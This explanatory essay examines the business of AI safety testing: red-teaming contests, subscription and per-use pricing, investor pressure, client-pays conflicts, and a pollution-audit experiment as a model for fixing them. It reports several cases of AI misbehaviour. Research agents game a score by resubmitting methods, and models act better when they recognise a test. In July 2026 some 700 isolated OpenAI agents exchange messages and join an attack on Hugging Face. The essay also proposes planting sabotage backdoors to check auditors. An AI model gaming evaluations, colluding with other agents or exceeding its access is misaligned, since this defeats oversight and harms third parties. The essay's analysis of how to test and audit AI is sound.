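Paying per engagement suits a developer that wants a thorough test before a launch. But the supplier's income depends on its customers' release dates, so its staff may be overworked one month and idle the next. Eric expected this uneven demand for red-teaming and thought businesses would pay by subscription. Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* recommends retesting after every update to the model, its instructions or the customer's rules, which gives customers a reason to pay all year.

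Per-use pricing works well for small businesses but not for frontier developers. At Tumeryk's AWS Marketplace rate, a company that sends 100 million tokens a month would pay $1,900 for the 95 million above its allowance. A developer that sends a trillion would pay about $20 million a month. Such a developer would negotiate a much lower rate or build its own software, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

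In a prize contest, the sponsor pays for attacks that work rather than for hours spent looking for them. Sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the total prize money to $170,000 in a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. For that money, sponsors get thousands of people looking for attacks.

Contestants don't earn much on average. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a gaming company, who made $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. Bettridge started because he found it funny to see a model fail, and a contest depends on many people taking part partly for fun. Contests are less suitable for slow, specialised work such as testing whether a model could help someone make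 a biological weapon, because few people have the knowledge and the developer wouldn't want thousands of strangers to try.

In a research partnership, the supplier may accept less money in return for data or a publication. Gray Swan offers joint publications with researchers at Carnegie Mellon. It also worked with AISI, AISI's American counterpart CAISI, and several developers to build the benchmark that Anthropic now uses. The partners haven't published how they shared the cost.

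Developers can also compensate outside firms partly with model access and computing credits. A testing firm can't get access to a developer's unreleased model anywhere else, and early access helps it find attacks before its competitors do. Credits can cost the developer much less than their face value. If it spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges, $1 million in credits costs it $400,000. But a startup can't pay salaries with credits, and they are worth less than $1 million to it if it would otherwise have used a cheaper model. Developers publish no standard terms for such deals.

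Developers get some tests for free. Eric warned that evaluation companies would have to compete with non-profits that work for free and with government audits. AISI, a government institute, tested both Astra and Opus 5. A company that charges for similar tests has to be quicker, more specialised, or available whenever the developer needs it, which a government institute with its own priorities can't promise. Gray Swan's contests are a good example of a service that adds to free testing, since AISI chose to run one with the company.

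### Why a test is easier to sell than a design

A customer can try Shade for free on its own system and see within days whether it finds anything. A successful attack is also easy to verify, because the customer can repeat it and watch the model fail. No single demonstration can show as clearly that a design is safe.

Testing firms charge developers for searching for attacks. This mostly avoids the disclosure paradox, which should make attacks hard to sell because they are information too. The developer agrees to pay before anyone knows what the search will find, and it can judge the firm by the results of earlier searches. After the developer fixes the flaws a search finds, it needs somebody to look for new ones.

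Benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting Gray Swan's earlier benchmark because Claude models were already close to the best possible score, and adopted a newer, more varied one. A company with a steady supply of new attacks can keep replacing its tests.

A disappointing test also costs much less than a disappointing design. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 for a test that finds nothing. It loses $200,000 at most, and it learns a little about its model. If it instead spends $100 million training a model to an outsider's design and the model is no safer, it loses most of that money and several months. A developer can also hire three testing firms at once and drop the worst, but it can't easily build one model to three different designs.

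Developers also need results to put in their system cards, and a test produces them in time for the launch. Gray Swan advertises its methods as "built to be cited". A new design may take years to produce a result that a developer could publish. *The case for AGI safety products* similarly argues that theoretical safety research is badly suited to companies because it has no clear business case.

Gray Swan offers one product that changes the model itself. It trains models with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, and claims that this barely reduces the model's capability. It aims the service at developers that let anyone download their models. They can't rely on an outside filter because users can remove it, so protection inside the model is worth more to them. A buyer could test Gray Swan's claim fairly easily by attacking the model and measuring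 its other abilities before and after the training. Gray Swan names no customer that has bought the service.

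## Few buyers, outside investors and the pull on a company's work

Tests are easier to sell than designs, but a testing firm still has few frontier developers to sell to. Epoch AI counts five. A firm that earns the same amount from each would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Most of these developers also employ their own safety researchers, so a supplier competes with its customers' staff.

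### Building a test or buying one

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model would secretly sabotage a programming task. An outside firm has a test ready and charges $500,000 to run it. The developer's researchers could build a similar test for $600,000 and run it for $200,000 per model, but building it would delay the next release by two weeks. The table uses invented figures.

| Cost to the developer | Outside firm, each model | Own staff, first model | Own staff, each later model |
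|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $500,000 | None | None |
| Staff and computing | $100,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Two-week delay | None | $2,000,000 | None |
| Risk of a leak | $500,000 | None | None |
| Value of an outsider's name | −$300,000 | None | None |
| Total | $800,000 | $2,800,000 | $200,000 |

The leak figure assumes that hiring the firm adds a one-in-200 chance of a leak that would cost $100 million. The outsider's name has value because customers and governments are more likely to trust a result that the developer didn't produce itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives trust as one reason for using outsiders. Another is protection against blind spots, which depends more on the tester's skill than on its name.

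For the first model, hiring the firm saves the developer $2 million. After that, the developer's own staff can do the work for a quarter of the firm's price. Over four models, the developer would spend $3.2 million if it hired the firm every time and $3.4 million if it built the test straight away. It would spend the least, $2 million, by hiring the firm once and building its own test in the meantime, which would leave the firm with one contract instead of four.

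The firm could keep the customer by inventing new tests faster than the developer can copy the old ones. The developer might also stay if it values the firm's name at more than $900,000 per model. Or the firm could hide how the test works. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the prompts that an outside evaluator uses. Hiding the prompts makes the test harder for a developer to rebuild, but it also makes the failures harder to fix.

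A law can require developers to hire outsiders even when their own staff could do the work. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, according to MINT Lab. But a compliance audit checks whether a company has followed rules, so large accounting firms may be better placed to win that work than a startup that specialises in tricking models.

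Developers can also cut their own safety staff. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A developer that makes such cuts might hire more outsiders as replacements or might want fewer tests.

### Automated alignment researchers

In the example, the developer needs $600,000 of its researchers' time to build a test. AI may make that kind of work much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

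Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate monitor read the code and rejected shortcuts such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small, openly available model on one chip for about 30 minutes, and an evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and improve on them.

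Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method with uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another scores 60%, but it scores zero if it closes none of the gap on the second. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

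The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In its summary, Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. However, the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, and the 85% is the average of the agents' final results across runs. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

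The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and better equipment, might have done better than the 28 who took part.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips they used for training, and tested about 150 methods. One researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200 and produced one idea, which was not tested.

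Anthropic then gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten problems in the study. No outside supplier could have run this experiment, because only Anthropic had the unfinished model.

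Anthropic has made at least one other attempt to automate such work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models make good researchers, but it has released the code for both projects, so outsiders can check the results.

The method needs a problem that people can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research is too hard to check, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even in a study with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

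Automated research most threatens startups that sell training methods, because a developer's agents may find a comparable method within hours. Startups that sell good benchmarks could benefit, because a developer with automated researchers will need many varied measures of the same problem. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Startups can also run Anthropic's code, but they will have to pay for access to models that a developer already owns.

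### What suppliers earn

Few suppliers publish their revenue. The Information obtained figures for HiddenLayer, which sells software that protects AI models from attack. The company had annualised revenue of more than $5 million when it told potential investors that it was aiming for $10 million by the end of 2024 and $30 million by the end of 2025. The figures came from one person who had spoken to the company's executives. The Information concluded that corporate buyers had been slow to pay for this kind of protection. HiddenLayer's figures are old, and the market has grown since.

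Apollo Research provides indirect evidence about the frontier market. It tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate. By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. Yet it was still seeking recurring donations of at least $1 million, and its leaders were spending much of their time raising money (Apollo Research, 2024). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had recommended a grant of $2,178,700. Apollo Research may have done some tests cheaply or for free, but its income from even these five companies apparently didn't cover its costs.

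### Why investors want a larger market

Venture capital funds expect many of their investments to fail, so they look for companies that could become very large. Suppose a fund invests in a testing firm at a $200 million valuation and hopes for ten times its money. The firm would have to be worth $2 billion. If such firms sell for ten times their annual revenue, it would need $200 million in revenue a year, which is 400 tests at $500,000 each. That is 80 tests a year for each of the five developers, far more than they could use.

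The firm therefore has to charge far more or sell to other businesses. Gray Swan is spending part of its latest funding on the second option. Selling to ordinary businesses can make a supplier more financially secure, because it no longer depends on a handful of developers. But these customers will ask for different things than the developers do, and their requests will take up the same engineers' time.

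In this larger market, a startup could also end up competing with a former customer that sells a security product built on a model the startup once tested. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger than Existential* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic moving into paid tools for cyber-defence.

### When a developer buys the supplier

Investors can also get their money back by selling the company, and a frontier developer is an obvious buyer. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks. The deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions.

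Promptfoo was less than two years old and had raised about $23 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026). It had just over 20 employees. OpenAI says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools.

OpenAI and Promptfoo didn't disclose the acquisition price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that investors valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. Both cite the data company PitchBook, and neither figure is the acquisition price.

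OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the acquisition as part of a push to reduce risks for corporate customers. OpenAI was buying a feature for a product it sells, which is different from hiring someone to find faults in its most capable models.

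OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could still make many businesses' agents safer, since security tests will come with the platform and customers won't have to buy them separately. OpenAI also promised to continue Promptfoo's open-source project. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's management can copy the code and develop it independently, though OpenAI will employ the people who know it best.

Neutrality is harder to preserve after an acquisition. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that businesses using models from several developers may now prefer a tester that none of those developers owns, even though Promptfoo still works with Anthropic's and Google's models. Sacra is predicting what buyers will do, not reporting that customers have left.

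The loss of neutrality would matter more if a developer bought a firm such as Gray Swan. If OpenAI owned the firm, for example, Anthropic would be very unlikely to give it early access to an unreleased model. The other developers would have one fewer outside tester to choose from, and the firm's staff might spend their time on the new owner's priorities.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety companies

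Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, thinks that with the right products, a company can make money from work that serves its purpose. He wrote *The case for AGI safety products* to accompany Apollo Research's conversion from a non-profit project into a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said it converted because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and a new team began building products, starting with software that monitors AI agents as they write code.

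Hobbhahn uses "AGI" to mean AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or more. He defines AGI safety products as those that "both meaningfully increase AGI safety and are profitable". Improving such a product for its customers should also make frontier systems safer. A tool that helps alignment researchers run better tests could qualify, but a chatbot that a safety company sells to cover its costs would not.

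His case depends mainly on whether customers' demands are close enough to what would reduce extreme risks. He thinks those demands have moved closer since late 2024, when mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted began to appear in real models. A company whose AI agent has deleted a database has a reason to pay for monitoring, and the same monitoring might later catch an agent that does damage on purpose.

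Hobbhahn also expects the market to grow with AI. Computer security accounts for roughly 5–10% of spending on information technology, and he thinks AI safety could take a similar share. He concedes the share might be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy. The comparison counts all security spending, most of which has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

Another argument for outside investment is the cost of computing. Hobbhahn estimated that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks investors can supply such sums faster than donors can. The experiments by Chen and colleagues make his estimate more plausible, but they also suggest that some useful automated research costs very little.

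Finally, he doubts that companies interested only in profit will build the necessary protection. They might enter the market after a disaster, when customers were already asking for protection, but he wants it built beforehand. He also thinks that such companies would struggle to hire people who understand the risks.

All of this depends on lessons from current products applying to more capable systems. Hobbhahn expects the first AGI systems to be descendants of today's language models, with much more training on long tasks. If he is right, companies should be able to adapt a good system for building tests or recording agents' actions rather than replace it.

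Today's agents mostly do harm by mistake and rarely try hard to hide it. A monitor trained on thousands of these mistakes may recognise similar ones in a much more capable model but miss deliberate sabotage, which is the most important danger. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising product, but he acknowledges that nobody has verified in practice that it will transfer and sell widely.

### Getting pulled sideways

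Hobbhahn gives three examples of how a company could be "pulled sideways", away from safety and towards easier profits. In the first, a company sells safety evaluations to developers, who then ask for tests of general capability and training environments, which pay better. In the second, a company finds that customers use its safety monitor to analyse how capable their agents are, and starts to improve it for that purpose. In the third, frontier developers turn out to be too small a market, so the company sells other businesses products that have no clear benefit for more advanced AI.

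A startup can turn a test into a training environment without rewriting much code. For example, it can measure a model's hacking ability by giving the model a few attempts on a practice network. If a developer lets the model try thousands of times on the same network and rewards each success, the model learns to hack better. The startup could charge more for the network when it is used for training.

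Hobbhahn worries that founders will persuade themselves that such moves are good for safety. They might argue that selling training environments will pay for more safety research, or that building an ordinary monitor will teach them how to build a better safety monitor. He thinks both arguments can be true, which makes self-deception hard to spot. Founders could help guard against this by writing down in advance how much of the extra income will go to safety research, then checking a year later whether it did.

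A more basic objection from people who prefer non-profits is that customers usually buy something because it is useful to them now, not because it reduces risks to everyone else. Non-profits also have to please their donors, but donors to AI safety generally want the risks to fall, even if they misjudge how to reduce them.

Suppose one coding monitor catches 95% of accidental file deletions and 20% of deliberate sabotage, while another catches 85% and 80%. A business whose agents cause 100 accidental deletions a year, with no known sabotage, would probably buy the first because it stops ten more deletions a year. The second gives far better protection against sabotage, which is rarer but possibly much worse.

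Apollo Research used to share some of this concern. When it launched in 2023, it said it would ideally get all its money from donors or governments, and that trying to maximise profits from audits or tools would create "obvious perverse incentives". But it left open the possibility of a for-profit company if donations were scarce and it found a product that would sell and also improve safety. Its search for donors in late 2024 suggests that donations were at least somewhat scarce.

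### Scale, speed and feedback

One reader of Hobbhahn's post replied that founders shouldn't worry so much about their first product, because they could build whatever customers want, grow, and return to frontier safety later with more money and staff. This is plausible, since many successful startups have changed direction. However, by then the company will have investors who backed the first product and employees who know how to make it. The founders will need to persuade the rest of the company to return to the harder problem.

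Speed is a more convincing advantage. Luthien, a small safety organisation that also decided to become a public benefit corporation, complained that grants move more slowly than the market it wants to influence. It was still waiting for the American tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. Hobbhahn guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average, though individual funders vary.

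Supporters of for-profit companies add that customers provide a check on bad ideas. A startup finds out quite soon if nobody wants its product, while a research group with a patient donor can work on the wrong problem for years. This check helps with common failures, because customers can report each one and see whether the next version prevents it. It works much less well for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because a product can sell for years before anyone learns whether it would have prevented one.

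Hobbhahn suggests funding a team for six months before it chooses a legal form. The money then becomes an investment if the team finds a suitable product, or a donation if it doesn't. He cites the startup programme Seldon Lab as one that comes close to this idea. But Luthien says Seldon Lab required it to be for-profit to join the early 2026 group, so it had to choose before the programme could help it find out which form suited its work.

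### Companies that moved and one that mostly hasn't

Haize Labs is the clearest documented case of a supplier moving away from work with frontier developers. Leonard Tang co-founded it in 2024, and it did red-teaming and built safeguards with those developers. Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys software firms, acquired it in September 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*. The Haize Labs team became Beacon's applied research group.

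Beacon owns 45 software companies, whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies". Tang, now its vice president of AI research, said that the harder problem was making AI useful for businesses outside the Fortune 500. That is a worthwhile aim, and Haize Labs had already helped some small businesses for free. But the sale closely matches Hobbhahn's third example, although Haize Labs went further than adding business customers and became part of a company that serves them. There is no public evidence that a shortage of frontier work caused the sale.

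There are too few public cases to say how often suppliers abandon their original purpose. Luthien has changed its legal form, but that alone doesn't mean it has abandoned its purpose. Critics also cite Anthropic, but its history is a poor guide to what happens to companies that sell safety services, because it mainly sells its own models.

Apollo Research has done two things that a company concerned only with pleasing developers would have avoided, which is some evidence that it resists this pull. In February 2026, just over two weeks after announcing its conversion, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research* page. On the same page, it reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was more capable of sabotaging AI research than earlier models.

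Its public work has also stayed close to its original subject. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testers need access comparable to an employee's throughout a model's development, and Hobbhahn testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI. Wider access would create more work for testers such as Apollo Research, but the recommendation directly concerns frontier risks. The company is developing its coding monitor, Watcher, alongside its studies of how scheming emerges. The split of its staff and revenue between Watcher and this research would be better evidence of its focus than its publications, but that split isn't public.

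### What a company's structure can prevent

Public benefit status lets directors turn down profitable work but binds them only loosely. A supplier could move entirely from safety tests to training environments and argue that the income serves its stated purpose in the long run.

Apollo Research added what it calls mission seats to its board, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the company's mission first. The first went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and used to work at OpenAI. He holds one of the board's three seats, and if the board grows to six, mission directors will hold two. Mission directors can question decisions and warn the public by resigning, but the other directors will always have enough votes to overrule them.

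The company also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit, and paid that amount. The payment addresses the risk that investors would profit from research that donors had paid for, but it doesn't affect what the new company does with that research.

A limit on how much revenue can come from one client would reduce the harm if that client left or made unreasonable demands. But there are only five large frontier developers, so a limit of 10% each would force a firm to earn at least half its revenue in the wider market, where Hobbhahn fears it may lose its focus. With a limit of 25%, four frontier developers could provide all its revenue. Neither limit would help if all the clients wanted training environments.

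Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment. Fair payment could also help keep a firm on safety work, because a firm that can support itself through safety tests has less reason to look for better-paid work. The firm would still need enough savings to survive refusing a large contract, and investors may prefer to spend that money on growth.

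Non-profit ownership is a stronger protection if the non-profit controls the votes. It could then refuse to sell the company to a developer, or stop the company from entering a business that made models more dangerous. But the non-profit's directors can change their minds, and they may allow outside investment when the company needs money. OpenAI's non-profit origins didn't keep it from becoming a large commercial company. It began in 2015, added a for-profit arm in 2019, and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, according to *There’s a bigger story in the OpenAI for-profit news* (2025).

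Some safety work has no buyers, and changing a company's ownership structure doesn't create them. Hobbhahn himself would keep theoretical research and most AI governance work outside for-profit companies. Apollo Research still funds its governance work and part of its research with donations, so it can study some questions that have no paying customer, as long as donors support it.

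## Whether a safety firm paid by the developer can be believed

Donations let Apollo Research study questions that no customer would pay for. But when Apollo or another supplier tests a frontier model, the developer usually chooses the tester and often pays it. Companies hire their auditors under the same client-pays arrangement, and most credit rating agencies earn their money from the borrowers they rate.

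### How honest tests can mislead

A developer can influence what the public learns without asking anyone to lie, because it picks the tester, sets the scope of the test, controls access to the model, approves what the tester publishes, and decides whether to rehire it.

A developer's decisions about which testing firms to rehire can change the results even when each firm honestly believes in its own standard. Suppose half of all firms are strict and report a serious problem in 60% of the models they test, while the other half are lenient and report one in 20% of theirs. A developer starts with a firm picked at random, and whenever a firm reports a serious problem, there is a 50% chance that the developer replaces it with another random firm. A strict firm therefore loses the contract after 30% of its tests, and a lenient one after 10%. In the long run, lenient firms do three-quarters of the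 testing, and the share of models with a reported problem falls from 40% to 30%. The developer may even have had a sensible reason for each change, such as a late report.

The scope of a test and the tester's access to the model affect the findings more directly. A tester that the developer hires to check whether a model refuses to help with weapons can truthfully report that it refuses, without checking whether it sabotages code. A tester that sees only the model's answers may miss a plan that appears in its written reasoning.

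In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. These terms give OpenAI a lot of control over publication. Testers can use their work for non-commercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. The contract terms and anything testers discover by using an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. Under one extract, most of these duties end after two years, but by then customers will probably have moved on to newer models.

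OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a report.

OpenAI also says that it never makes payment depend on the results. That rules out the most direct pressure, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset its customer. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

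### The case for letting developers pay

Only the developer can give access to the model before release. The developer also knows when it needs the results and can pay extra for speed or rare expertise. A government institute or charity might not finish before the release.

Developers also have good reasons to want the truth. If a tester finds a way to steal customers' files, the developer would much rather learn about it before launch than after. Having the developer pay works quite well for this private advice. The arrangement is less trustworthy when the developer uses the same test to reassure the public, because the developer then benefits more from a mild result than from an accurate one.

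Supporters of this business model also point out that a tester depends on its reputation, since a firm that clears an AI model shortly before it causes a disaster will struggle to find customers. However, this works only if the failure becomes public and people can connect it to something the firm should have found. Some customers may also prefer a lenient tester. Duflo and colleagues explain that when a company chooses its own auditor, an auditor can win business through a reputation for leniency. A developer needs a strict tester if it wants to convince a sceptical government, but not if it just wants an outside name in its system card.

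Developers sometimes let outsiders publish bad news. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. The researchers reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack.

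The investigators spent only six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the client-pays model comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit, and most hire and pay a private firm to do it. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

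Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking the required samples.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around two large cities to it for two years. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

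In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom they paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

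Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors under the old system also reported readings that were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). The new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

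Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one. This suggests the incentives rather than the auditors' character made the difference.

The researchers also measured pollution at both groups of factories about six months after the last audits. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest factories had cut theirs the most. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

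Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They think the changes support one another. For example, surprise checks do less good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does less good if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

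### What an AI version would need

Random assignment and a central fund would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into the fund, and someone independent of them could choose the testers. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because deception has no agreed unit, whereas pollution has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it. Two good testers can reach different conclusions about the same model because they used different tests, and the second tester isn't necessarily right.

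A second team can easily confirm a failure that a tester reports, but finding what the tester missed is much harder. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes secretly changing something to see whether the monitor reports it. A fund could train a copy of a model to sabotage code in rare circumstances, mix it in with ordinary models, and record which firms noticed. A firm that found eight of ten planted faults would have earned some trust, although natural faults may be harder to find.

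AI also offers far fewer chances to compare testers. The Gujarat study covered hundreds of factories and between 34 and 42 audit firms. If five frontier developers each released four models a year, repeating 20% of the tests would give four comparisons a year, which is too few to rank the testers. Testers also specialise, so a random choice might assign jailbreak experts to test for scheming. The fund would have to choose from the few firms with the right skills, and the developer would have to trust whichever firm it chose with its secrets.

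The factories knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their cleaning equipment harder that day. Similarly, AI models can behave better during a test if they recognise that they are being tested. The nearest equivalent to a surprise visit would be examining records of what a model did in real use, which requires much more access than running a few prepared tests.

The biggest difference from AI is that Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Better information reduced pollution because the factories expected the regulator to act on it. If AI developers face no penalty for a bad result, assigning auditors at random might produce more honest reports without making the models safer.

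### Zico Kolter and other shared interests

Zico Kolter is Gray Swan's chief scientist and helps oversee OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, still listed him as chair of the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit. The committee can order extra safeguards or stop a model's release. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance.

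Kolter's expertise is an advantage, since a committee that understands red-teaming is harder to fool. He also sits only on the non-profit's board, while almost all the other directors sit on the company's board too. But Gray Swan earns money when OpenAI hires it, and Gray Swan's results could influence whether Kolter's committee lets OpenAI release a model. If Gray Swan found a serious flaw late in the process, Kolter would have to judge his own company's work and OpenAI's response to it. There is no evidence that he has acted improperly.

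OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to have conflict-of-interest policies and to give yearly training to directors who sit on both boards. Kolter sits on only one, so the training requirement doesn't cover him. OpenAI has apparently not published a rule on when he must stay out of decisions involving Gray Swan. A reasonable rule would keep him out of decisions about hiring, paying and assessing the company, and would require the committee to say when he had stepped aside.

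If Kolter recused himself, the committee would still have Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined in September. But its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

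Investments create similar conflicts. White Circle's backers include employees of frontier developers, and Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. There seems to be no public count of how often developers' employees invest in safety suppliers, and startups rarely publish a full list of shareholders. An employee who puts $50,000 into a supplier valued at $50 million would have a stake worth $1 million if the valuation reached $1 billion, before dilution by later investors. A large contract from the employee's own company could help raise the supplier's valuation.

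A possible sale can matter even more than an investment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire has since agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Its refusal to sell suggests that it values its independence, but a supplier open to such an offer would risk losing far more than a fee if it upset the likely buyer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement with Goodfire and three other assessors, and includes a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The disclosures will be most useful if they cover employees' investments and any talks about a sale.

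### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside assessors rely on a developer's staff to explain its systems and tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety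 organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

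OpenAI gave no public details of the breach, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Either way, its remaining employees may be cautious with assessors, because they don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong. Clear written rules on what staff can tell assessors would help, and so would a right for assessors to speak to staff in private.

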